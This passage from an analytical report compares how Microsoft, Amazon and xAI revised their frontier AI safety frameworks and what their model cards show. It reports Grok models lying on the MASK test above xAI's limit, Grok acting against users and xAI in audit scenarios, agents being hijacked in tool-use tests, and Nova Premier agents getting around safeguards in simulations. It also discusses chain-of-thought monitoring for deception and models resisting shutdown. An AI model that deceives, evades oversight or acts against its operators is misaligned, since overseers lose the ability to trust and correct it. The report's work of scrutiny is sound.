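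Microsoft no longer has to repeat a model's deeper assessment on a fixed schedule. The 2025 text required a repeat at least every six months. The new text requires one only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as letting customers fine-tune the model. If Microsoft completed a model's first deeper assessment in March 2026 and kept the model on the market for two years, it would have had to repeat the assessment at least three times before March 2028 under the old text, but might not have to repeat it at all under the new one.

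The change is defensible because running the same tests on the same model every six months is expensive and may turn up nothing. Microsoft also still screens models at least every six months, which could show that a model has become more useful with new tools.

The case against it is that an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people learn to use it better. Someone may find a prompt that gets around its refusals, or build software that lets it carry out an attack from start to finish. Microsoft's two examples of a change in a model's risk profile both involve fine-tuning, though a generous reading could cover these cases too. The testers may also have better tests than they did the first time. With a fixed date, they have to test the model again even if nobody has noticed a problem.

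Microsoft added a screening after post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after it has learned from text. Screening at this point matters more than it used to, because reinforcement learning during post-training can greatly improve a model's reasoning. The old text already required a screening before deployment, when post-training would normally be over, so the benefit of the added one is that Microsoft has more time to react before the planned release if it shows a jump in ability.

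The wording on outside evaluators is firmer, but Microsoft keeps a lot of discretion. In 2025, outsiders took part in evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft now writes that it engages qualified third parties, that it discloses their role "where applicable", and that internal experts independent of the model's developers decide whom to involve. That independence is useful because a team that wants to release its model has a reason to avoid a critical outsider. But the outsider's job may be only to review tests that Microsoft ran itself, and Microsoft sets no risk level at which outside testing becomes compulsory.

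Microsoft's revised framework also describes what the company does after a serious incident. It investigates, reports to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", fixes what it can, and reviews what went wrong. This goes further than the 2025 text, though Microsoft probably added it because SB 53 and the Code both require companies to deal with incidents. Microsoft also kept its promise to protect employees who raise concerns, and it now encourages all employees to raise them. xAI deleted its equivalent promise four months later.

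In the same passage on monitoring, Microsoft dropped its only reference to checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In 2025 Microsoft had listed automated monitoring of this text as something it used "as appropriate". This was only an example, so Microsoft could have stopped doing it without clearly breaking the framework. Zhu doesn't count the loss of an example as a material change, for much the same reason.

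Even so, it was odd to remove this while adding loss of control, because a model's written reasoning is one of the few places where operators might see it planning to deceive them. Microsoft may still monitor that reasoning, and may have had a technical reason to stop relying on it, but the change log doesn't give one.

### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft now reviews the framework yearly instead of every six months, a change it attributes in the log to "regulatory obligations". The yearly interval comes from the minimum in both SB 53 and the Code, but reviews every six months would also have met that minimum, so the law didn't force the change. Microsoft's promise to publish material revisions within 30 days also follows SB 53, whose minimum is firmer than what Microsoft had before.

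The claim about the deeper assessment is harder to check because Microsoft doesn't name the "emerging industry standards" it means. Elsewhere in the document, it does name specific sources, including ISO/IEC 42001, several NIST publications, and a Frontier Model Forum technical report on thresholds.

Other companies' practices only partly support the claim. The South Korean company Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its 2026 framework replaced this schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, according to Zhu. This is close to what Microsoft did.

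Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its rule requiring a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, but introduced risk reports every three to six months. xAI had no fixed interval when Microsoft made its change, and adopted a yearly one in June. The Code commits signatories to updating their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, except for models that haven't changed.

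The claim that other developers also reassess models when something changes is fair, but calling this a standard is a stretch, since Anthropic and the Code both combine it with a regular schedule. Microsoft has a regular schedule for the screening but not for the deeper assessment, which would show whether a model can help build a weapon.

Microsoft gave a fuller account seven months later in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which Lagonsin (2026) covered in early September in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*. The company writes that it revised the framework to align with emerging regulation and to reflect internal and external feedback. It mentions the two new capabilities and the new disclosures about risk modeling and outside evaluators, but not the longer intervals.

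Microsoft also writes that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, much of what looks new in the framework, including the passages on risk modeling, incidents and outside evaluators, is existing practice written down for regulators. Publishing it would still be useful, because outsiders can now hold Microsoft to it.

The statement is harder to reconcile with the deeper assessment, which Microsoft had promised to repeat at least every six months before withdrawing the promise. Microsoft may still repeat the assessment that often, in which case it could have left the promise in the framework. It may never have done so, which would have broken the 2025 framework if any model had qualified. Or no model may have had its first deeper assessment long enough ago for a second to be due, so the rule had never applied.

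The last explanation is the most innocent and may well be right, since Microsoft had released few large general-purpose models by then. A dated list of the models that had been through the deeper assessment would settle the question.

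## Amazon's framework and the search for a revision

Amazon appears to have published only one version of its safety framework, which it posted in February 2025 for the Seoul deadline. The remaining questions are what Amazon promised, whether the text is still current, and why Amazon might have left it unchanged while xAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs.

### What Amazon promised

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has five pages of policy and a three-page appendix on security. Its main commitment is that Amazon "will not deploy" a frontier model that exceeds its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. There are three thresholds:

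- **Weapons.** The model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model can help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI research.** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

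To cross the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, a model must also provide "material uplift", meaning that it helps people substantially more than publicly available research or tools do. Amazon describes measuring this with controlled trials that compare people with and without the model. Comparing a model with public resources is sensible, because one that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. But the baseline rises over time. If "tools" includes other companies' downloadable models, an Amazon model has to be more dangerous to cross the same threshold each time those improve. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search, so the company may not interpret "tools" that broadly.

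Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to measure the most a model can do in the three areas. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a second evaluation to see whether they work. If people can still reliably get dangerous help, Amazon won't deploy the model until it has better safeguards. Amazon runs these tests during training, before release, and before any major update that could make a released model meaningfully more capable.

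The testers must report a crossed threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Amazon also promises to publish information about the safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model.

The commitments are firmly worded, but Amazon decides which safeguards count as "appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes company frameworks generally for making commitments that are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

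The ban also covers only deployment, and METR found no condition for halting development. This matters most for automated AI research, because a model that could replace Amazon's researchers would be most dangerous inside Amazon, before any customer had used it. Amazon would have to protect such a model from theft and misuse, but nothing in the framework would stop the company from using it in-house.

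Finally, Amazon promises to "revisit this Framework at least annually and update it as necessary", and to update it as needed after significant technological developments. Amazon could keep the first promise by reviewing the framework each year and changing nothing, and it never promised to publish the outcome.

### Whether a later version exists

The evidence that the text of Amazon's framework stayed the same is good up to January 2026 and thinner after that. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company documents, had a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but only a publication entry for Amazon. Around the start of November, Amazon submitted its voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Every link to the framework in that report leads to the February 2025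 file. The online copy still listed the same three dangers in June 2026, though Amazon had little reason to edit a report about 2025.

Amazon's researchers were still using the framework in January 2026. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a new model in the same three areas as Amazon's July 2025 report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025).

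Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no later version of Amazon's framework. They did not cover the legal pages of AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Amazon's securities filings or the AI Office's website, so they could have missed a revision that Amazon posted only in those places.

As far as the public record shows, Amazon has left every existing commitment unchanged and added no new ones, whereas xAI and Microsoft both withdrew some of theirs.

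### What the new rules would add

The February 2025 text covers only two of the Code's four named risks. It also leaves out several subjects that the Code and SB 53 both require.

| Subject | Amazon's public text | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No threshold | Measurable tiers | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Measurable tiers | Not on its list |
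| Form of the thresholds | One per danger, in words | Tiers, with an estimate of when a model will pass the highest one reached | The company chooses and describes them |
| Condition for going ahead | Applies to deployment | Applies to development, release and use | The company sets its own |
| In-house use | No specific rule | Part of the risk assessment | The company must describe its approach |
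| Security of weights | A long list of measures | Also a written goal naming the attackers | The company must describe its approach |
| Serious incidents | Escalation and fixes | Also reports to the AI Office | Also reports to the state |

Loss of control is the most serious gap in Amazon's framework. A model could deceive its operators or resist shutdown without reaching any of the three thresholds. The closest one, automated AI research, measures how much research a model can do, not whether it follows instructions while doing it.

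Amazon could have narrowed these gaps with little work. Microsoft, for example, added loss of control and manipulation to its framework without setting thresholds for either. Amazon could also have covered some items on SB 53's list with almost no work, because it already described its outside testers, its security for model weights and the executives who approve a release.

### The Nova cutback and Ergo

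Amazon has changed its models far more than its framework. In late July 2026 Business Insider reported that the company was winding down most of its flagship Nova models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). The cut covered Nova Premier, the multimodal Nova Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* explains that Amazon put all four on what it calls "keep the lights on" status. Existing customers can still use these models, but Amazon now does little development work on them. It kept supporting others, including Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic.

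*Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson attributed the changes to customers' needs. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon was also moving its engineers and computing power to a single new frontier model, due at its re:Invent conference. That model is presumably Ergo, which Amazon's frontier research team released on 1 December. Ergo is built for software engineering and agents, and Amazon published its weights for anyone to download (Amazon, 2026).

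The cutback doesn't reduce what the framework covers, because the framework applies to all "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" and names no product line. It doesn't define "frontier", but Amazon advertises Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so the company could hardly argue that Ergo isn't covered.

In practice, Amazon may never have to test Nova Premier again. The framework requires a new test before a major update, and a model on "keep the lights on" status is unlikely to get such an update. Customers could keep using the model for years while other people find new ways around its safeguards.

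Ergo is a harder case because Amazon wrote the framework around models that run on its own servers. Amazon calls its filters on prompts and answers "a first and last line of defense" and promises quick fixes when someone finds a jailbreak, but neither helps once someone else runs a copy of the model on other hardware. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless, because Amazon has released them publicly. Amazon would have to rely on removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and making that training hard to undo. If an open-weights model crossed a threshold, those measures would probably not be enough, and on a strict reading of the framework Amazon couldn't release it.

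Ergo may be well short of the thresholds. It scored 65.4 on Amazon's in-house software engineering test, below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3) but above OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 (55.3). The test doesn't measure hacking. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gives Ergo 38 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. Kimi's weights are also public, so under a moving baseline Amazon could argue that Ergo provides no material uplift because attackers can already download a stronger model.

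### Why Amazon might have left the text alone

SB 53 may not apply to Amazon if it has never trained a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) says that Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb as for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (six operations per active parameter per token), Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, nine times the 33.5 trillion Microsoft used. With Microsoft's token count, Ergo would have taken about 1.1×10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold.

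Reinforcement learning would add to that total, and the estimate doesn't cover Nova Premier or any model Amazon hasn't released. If Nova Premier passed the threshold, winding it down wouldn't change Amazon's status, because the test is whether the company has ever trained such a model. Amazon is probably not a frontier developer under SB 53 yet, but it could soon become one because it has concentrated its computing power on one model. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) describes a company still determined to do more in AI than provide infrastructure.

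If that is right, California never required Amazon to publish or revise a framework. But the explanation is incomplete, because Microsoft was probably below the threshold too and still revised its framework. California's threshold also doesn't matter in Europe, where Amazon has signed the whole Code.

An updated version may therefore have gone only to the AI Office, which the Code allows. The February 2025 text could not meet the Code's requirements because it omits two of the four risks the Code names. If Amazon had a model that the EU's systemic risk rules covered, it either wrote a fuller framework for the regulator or failed to meet the commitments it had signed. If it had no such model before Ergo, it may have had no obligations to the AI Office until this month.

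Amazon last updated the public summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data on 27 July 2026, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. This is some sign that Amazon was keeping up its European paperwork, but it is weak evidence about the safety framework, because the duty to summarise training data also applies to models that pose no systemic risk.

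Alternatively, Amazon may have held its annual review, due by February 2026, and found nothing to change. This is plausible for the three thresholds, because Amazon had told the OECD that its testing helped its models "remain within defined safety thresholds", so it had no crossed threshold to respond to. Amazon also described a central governance team that works with others to review policies as technology, risks and best practices change, but gave no date or result for any review. It is less plausible that reviewers who had read the Code saw no reason even to mention loss of control, in the same month that Microsoft added it.

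The update may also be overdue. The framework lists Amazon's "AGI SF Lab" among the places where the company does safety research. This appears to be the AGI Lab that, as 李 reports, Amazon closed in July 2026. The outdated reference is minor, but it suggests that nobody has revised the public text since the closure. Amazon promised to update the framework every year and after significant technological developments, and releasing the weights of its leading model is a strong reason to review safeguards that depend on keeping them private.

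More than one of these explanations may be true. Amazon probably had no duty under California law to revise its framework, may have given the AI Office something more detailed, and seems to have neglected the public document. Its second annual review is due by February 2027 and will be the first since Amazon released Ergo.

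## What the companies did under their frameworks

Amazon did not revise its framework but changed how it tests its models. Microsoft revised its framework but reports that its operations stayed the same. A company's framework and its practices can evidently change independently, so new text in a framework adds a safeguard only if the company now does something it did not do before. The best public evidence of such changes in practice is in the reports that companies publish about their models.

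### Grok against xAI's two limits

From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI's framework limited how many restricted biology and chemistry questions its system could answer and how often a model could lie on MASK. The table compares those limits with the closest figures from each model card.

| Model and date of card | Restricted or dangerous requests that got through | Lying rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
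| *Limit until 30 June 2026* | *Under 5%* | *Under 50%* |
| Grok 4, 20 August 2025 | No figure | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 26 August 2025 | No figure | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 19 September 2025 | No figure | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | Filter alone: 3% (biology), 0% (chemistry); under attack, 20% and 12% | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026 | No figure | 27%, modified test |
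| Grok 4.5, 14 July 2026 | Whole system: 2.1% (biology), 3.3% (chemistry) | 0.67%, corrected test |
| Grok 4.6, 12 August 2026 | 0% for both | 1.9%, corrected test |

xAI reported seven MASK scores while the limit applied, and two of them were above it. It released both models anyway. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI explained that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns. Earlier in the same card, it had justified running the test on the grounds that people could use the model for general chat. As ailabwatch pointed out, the limit had no exception for particular uses.

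The second breach involved Grok 4 Fast, whose reasoning customers can turn off to get faster replies. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied in 63% of cases with reasoning off. A short instruction to be truthful cut that rate to 54%, still above the maximum acceptable rate in xAI's framework, and cut the rate with reasoning on to 21%. xAI had built an honesty instruction into Grok 4, but it left this one out of Grok 4 Fast and recommended that developers add it if their product depended on truthfulness.

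Both breaches came before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have penalized xAI for either.

Grok 4.1 scored one percentage point under the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying, but the model lied more than Grok 4 in both modes.

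By April, Grok 4.20 scored 27% on MASK, well within the limit, but xAI had modified the test without explaining how. The card compares this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test. Unless xAI reran Grok 4 on the modified test, the comparison reflects changes in both the model and the test. xAI also sold Grok 4.20 in a mode where several copies of the model work together, but published no MASK score for it because the test interferes with the copies' instructions. The limit still applied, so xAI released a product without showing that it met one of the company's own conditions.

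The limit on restricted questions is harder to check because xAI never published the rate the limit applies to. The closest figures it published are the miss rates for Grok 4.1's input filter, which for biology rose from 3% to 20% under attack.

To keep the whole system's answer rate below 5% under that kind of attack, the model would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of the biology questions that got past the filter. That seems unlikely, because xAI had described its safety training as teaching a model to answer anything that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited, and a technical question about growing a virus may not show any intent. In November 2025, xAI probably missed the 5% limit if it covered attacks, but probably met it if it covered only direct questions.

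### What changed in xAI's reports after June 2026

The later cards have better figures on biology and chemistry. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI measured refusals with every safeguard switched on, which is much closer to what a user would experience than a test of the filter alone. It also added a separate set of radiological and nuclear questions, and the model refused 97.9% of them. The MASK results improved too, but xAI had started changing that test in April, so the June rewrite did not cause the change in method.

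The filters may now cover fewer products. In August 2025, xAI wrote that it had deployed its biological and chemical filters "across all product surfaces", meaning every way of reaching the model. A year later, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 has such filters "on some deployment surfaces". This may only be looser wording, but if some customers now get the model without the filters, the 0% in the table may not apply to them. xAI's test of risky but not openly malicious biology questions may be a better guide for those customers. In that test, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 16.7% of the most severe questions and Grok 4.6 failed to refuse 9.3%.

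xAI's framework still lists loss of control as one of its four main risks, but the company's July and August model cards omit two related tests that its April card reported. The first was an automated audit in which a tool put Grok in invented situations and recorded whether it worked against the people it was supposed to serve. Grok 4.20 acted against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. The second, AgentDojo, measures how often an attacker can hijack a model while it is using tools. Attackers succeeded against Grok 4.20 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4. Without newer AgentDojo results, outsiders can't tell whether xAI fixed the hijacking problem.

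Conduct changed most clearly alongside the text in the area of hacking. xAI added hacking filters to its framework in June, and the July card was the first to describe controls like these and report how well they work. On HackerBench, a set of hacking tasks that xAI wrote, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful requests and Grok 4.6 with 6.9%, compared with 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison with rivals is weak evidence because xAI could tune its safeguards to its own tasks. The claim that the controls exist is much more credible, since customers would notice if the model never refused.

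xAI also still publishes late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on its model card. That is a big improvement on Grok 4, which Nolan found had come out with no safety report at all, but SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its summary of risks and test results no later than release. Unless xAI posted something earlier, it probably missed that deadline.

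The series also has gaps. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3*, a page in its catalog of models for cloud customers, refers readers to an xAI model card for that version, but searches did not turn up that card or one for Grok 4.7. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Grok 4.7 launched on 21 September.

The cards contain little about xAI's own use of its models. xAI describes having an earlier version of Grok 4.6 speed up the software that runs Grok. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which now run in the live chat service. This is an achievement, as xAI presents it, but a model rewriting the systems that run it is also the kind of in-house use that SB 53 asks large developers to manage. The card does not mention any risk review before xAI let the model do this, though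 xAI may have reported one confidentially to California.

### Microsoft's missing ratings

Microsoft has published much less evidence of whether it follows its framework. Searches found no rating under the framework, from low to critical, for any named Microsoft model, and no list of the models it had screened. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm whether any of them reached "high". A high rating seems unlikely judging only by size, since Microsoft's own models have so far been smaller than those of the leading developers.

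According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. Its red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. These totals don't show how many reviews concerned a frontier model, or how often a review led Microsoft to delay or cancel something.

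The report is more useful for showing when particular practices began. Microsoft's February 2026 framework added a passage on investigating serious incidents and reviewing them afterwards. The company had already written incident response playbooks on 13 topics in 2025, and processed over 11,000 submissions to its security response center that year. So at least part of the passage describes existing practice, which supports Microsoft's claim that the revision did not reflect a change in operations.

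Microsoft lists the framework update as one of its responses to the risk of loss of control, alongside practical work on AI agents. More than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on anticipating how agents might fail or be attacked, and the company started joint research with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on detecting attempts to compromise agents. This work is worth doing, but most of it would help customers and engineers manage an agent. None of it measures whether Microsoft's own models would try to avoid being corrected or shut down, which the framework now tracks.

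Microsoft tests other companies' models. For example, its catalog page for Grok 4.3 includes findings from Microsoft's own safety evaluations. A similar page giving the framework rating of each Microsoft model would take the company little work and would show whether it uses its thresholds.

### Amazon's two Nova evaluations

Amazon has published the fullest evaluations of the three companies, even though its framework hasn't changed. Krishna and colleagues tested Nova Premier against the framework's three thresholds in July 2025 and Nova 2.0 Lite against the same thresholds in January 2026. They changed several methods in between.

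| Part of the evaluation | Nova Premier, July 2025 | Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside study of weapons risk | Experts scored answers to 120 prompts | Nearly 800 people took part |
| Main finding of that study | Accurate answers to many prompts that it should have refused | Some help with planning radiological attacks |
| Human testing of hacking | Amazon's security staff tried to write malware and find unknown flaws with the model | Testers used it to attack practice networks |
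| Hacking puzzles solved, out of 40 | 1 alone, 3 with guidance | 4 alone, 6 with guidance |
| Automated AI research | Research engineering tasks and 100 simulations with several agents | Research engineering tasks |
| METR's role | Re-scored six tasks and read simulation logs | Reviewed transcripts and scores from Amazon |

Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, ran the weapons study on Nova Premier. It selected 120 prompts about biology, and three experts scored each answer blind. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. Amazon reports this as a 61% false-negative rate, which implies that experts had marked about 72 prompts that way. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

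Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's biological threshold, and Amazon judged the model safe to release. That is consistent with Amazon's framework, because a model crosses the threshold only if it lets a non-expert reliably make and deploy a weapon. A model can give a set of accurate answers and still fall well short of that. Nova Premier would have failed xAI's 5% limit by a wide margin on these prompts, although the two companies used different questions.

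For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon moved from grading answers to studying people, which better measures whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Nemesys placed the model below the weapons threshold but found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on that topic before any threshold required it to. This is the clearest case among the three companies of a published test leading to a specific new safeguard.

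The January report is also less precise than the one before it. Amazon doesn't give the size of the radiological effect, describe a comparison group or report a false-negative rate. It published no evidence that the new filters worked.

Amazon promises in its framework to measure the most a model can do, but some of the July results measured the model's safeguards as much as its abilities. In one hacking puzzle, Nova Premier outlined an attack, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. METR noticed the same problem in its review of the AI research tests and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. In January, METR wrote that Amazon had given it information that helped rule out a serious failure to draw out the model's abilities. That suggests Amazon took the criticism seriously, though the report doesn't state whether the safeguards were off in every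 test.

Without guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 hacking puzzles and Nova Premier solved one. Amazon calls this an uplift of 7.5%, but the difference is 7.5 percentage points. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the same set.

Amazon dropped its simulations with several agents, and its January report has nothing in their place. In July, judge models flagged behavior such as using tools unsafely or getting around safeguards in 56% of Nova Premier's simulations, compared with 33% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and decided none crossed a threshold. The simulations were the closest Amazon came to testing for loss of control, a risk its framework leaves out.

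METR's involvement also became narrower. Its January conclusion covers only the threshold for automated AI research, and METR said it relied mainly on results Amazon had shared. Amazon wrote in its introduction that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release", which is a broader claim than METR made in its own statement. METR also said that Amazon helped it put an upper limit on the time between internal use of the model and public release. That matters because a model can pose risks inside a company before customers get it. Amazon's framework has no specific rule on in-house use, so Amazon did more here than its framework required.

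In its framework, Amazon promises to provide information about a model's safety evaluation at launch. It published the January report at least eight weeks after making a version of Nova 2.0 Lite available in Nova Act, its agent product, though it may have published a shorter account with the model.

### Practices before and after each revision

For xAI and Microsoft, the reports show whether some of the practices in the revised frameworks came before or after the revision.

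| Practice and revised text | Visible before | Visible after |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025: review of test results before release | Yes, from August 2025 | Yes |
| xAI, December 2025: check for "oversight evasion" before wide internal use | No | Only a related audit, in April 2026 |
| xAI, June 2026: filters against hacking requests | No | Yes, from July 2026 |
| xAI, June 2026: harmful manipulation as a main risk | Yes, from August 2025 | No test results |
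| xAI, June 2026: estimates of how likely and severe each harm is | No | No |
| Microsoft, February 2026: incident investigation and review | Yes, in 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2026: loss of control and manipulation as tracked capabilities | No test results | No test results |

Only the hacking filters fit the pattern one would expect if a revision had added a safeguard. But xAI might have added them without a new framework, because its models had become much better at hacking. The order was reversed for manipulation, where xAI published test results until April and stopped after making manipulation a main risk. xAI may still be testing for it and sending the results only to the AI Office.

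### What company reports cannot show

The companies choose the tests, run most of them and decide which results to publish. An outside reader can check whether a published score is below a published limit, but usually can't check the score itself.

In August 2025, xAI reported in its Grok 4 model card that the model answered 0% of a set of thousands of harmful requests in six languages. Three months later, while testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that earlier results had covered only the English requests. The correct multilingual rates for Grok 4.1 were 7% with reasoning and 5% without. xAI disclosed the mistake itself, but nobody outside the company could have found it because the requests are private.

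In the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI wrote that it had scored the model on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with its usual safeguards on. In a later revision, SpaceXAI wrote that it ran these tests without any safeguards, but the scores were still 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. One of the descriptions must be wrong, unless the safeguards had no effect on the answers. The difference matters because a score with the safeguards on could understate what the model knows.

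The choice of test can also change the conclusion. On xAI's own collection of jailbreaks, Grok 4.6 gave disallowed help 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, the newer model did worse, at 3.9% compared with 1.5%. xAI published both results.

Outside testing helps but also has limits. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that, on a biosecurity benchmark, the version of Grok 4.6 then in service scored higher than any other model LatchBio had tested and much higher than versions it had tested earlier. The score combines refusing disguised dangerous requests with completing routine research, so it doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through. SpaceXAI publicized the result in its own post, and companies have less reason to publicize outside tests that go badly.

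LatchBio's finding also suggests that a company can change a model's behavior after release without renaming the model. A model card describes the version the company tested, but customers may be using a different one a month later. This change was apparently an improvement, but a change for the worse would be just as hard to see from the card, and only repeated testing of the live product would reveal it.

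## Whether legal exposure explains the narrower commitments

xAI and Microsoft withdrew some of their most specific promises just as governments were making such promises enforceable. An obvious explanation is legal exposure, the risk a company runs if its conduct departs from its published framework. If this explanation is right, SB 53 has an awkward side effect, because it gives companies a reason to promise less.

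### How a precise promise becomes a liability

Under SB 53, the state can penalize a large frontier developer for breaking promises that the developer chose to make. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company therefore gains nothing under the law by promising more than it has to, and each extra promise is another that the state could penalize it for breaking.

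Precise promises carry the most legal risk because a breach is easy to prove. If xAI still promised that its models would lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, anyone could run the public questions and show that a model had failed. Its current promise, to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, is much safer for xAI because the Attorney General would need internal records showing that the company skipped the assessment or ignored its result. A cautious lawyer would therefore cut a framework's numbers first, then its deadlines, and leave the general statements alone.

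The fine can hardly be the main worry, since $1 million per violation is very little for any of the three companies. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a court counted each release as one violation, selling a model that broke a limit would cost at most $1 million. If it counted each day on sale, selling the model for 90 days could cost $90 million. A lawsuit would also give the state's lawyers access to company records. A company that keeps to its own limit may have to delay a model, which could cost more than any fine.

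If legal exposure drove the revisions, companies should have removed numbers and deadlines that went beyond the legal minimum and kept the subjects the law requires them to cover. The changes should have come after the law, or at least after companies expected it. Companies should also have kept doing much of what they no longer promise, because their aim would be to avoid liability, not to save effort.

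### How well the revisions fit

| Change | Date | Does exposure predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI makes its emergency steps optional | August 2025 | Yes, but Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53 |
| xAI keeps both numerical limits | December 2025 | No |
| xAI deletes both limits | June 2026 | Yes |
| xAI stops mentioning outside assessors and its review before wide internal use | June 2026 | No, because SB 53 requires both subjects |
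| xAI promises to stop development if risks are unacceptable | June 2026 | No, though a breach would be hard to prove |
| Microsoft reviews its framework yearly instead of every six months | February 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft stops promising a deeper assessment every six months | February 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft still screens models every six months | February 2026 | No |
| Amazon keeps its promise not to deploy unsafe models | No revision | Only if Amazon thinks SB 53 doesn't apply to it |

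xAI's December 2025 version is the strongest evidence against the exposure argument. xAI declared that its framework complied with SB 53, and kept both numerical limits two days before the act made them enforceable. Two of its models had already broken the lying limit that autumn and summer. Any lawyer worried about exposure would have started with that sentence. The copying errors in the December text suggest that nobody at xAI read it closely, so perhaps exposure only began to matter when the company looked at the document properly. That may be what happened, but an explanation that allows for a delay of any length is hard to disprove.

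Legal exposure explains the June deletion of the lying limit much better. By then the limit wasn't blocking any release, and SpaceXAI kept publishing the lying rate without treating it as pass or fail. A company would do this if it wanted to keep running the test without being obliged to meet a limit.

The rest of the June rewrite made xAI's legal position in California worse. xAI removed what it had written about outside assessors and internal use, two subjects on SB 53's list, and seems to have published no justification. A lawyer trying to reduce exposure would be unlikely to create new violations. It is more likely that xAI started again from the EU Code's wording and left out whatever did not fit the new structure. That is probably also why the staff protections and the named partners were removed.

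Microsoft's case is different because SB 53 probably doesn't cover it yet. Microsoft moved to yearly reviews even though the law would have let it keep its stricter schedule, and fear of a penalty isn't needed to explain the change. Once a law sets a minimum, a company with a stricter standard can drop to that minimum without looking lax, and may even describe the change as compliance. If companies anchor on the law in this way, they should converge on the legal minimum wherever one is stated, whether or not the law applies to them.

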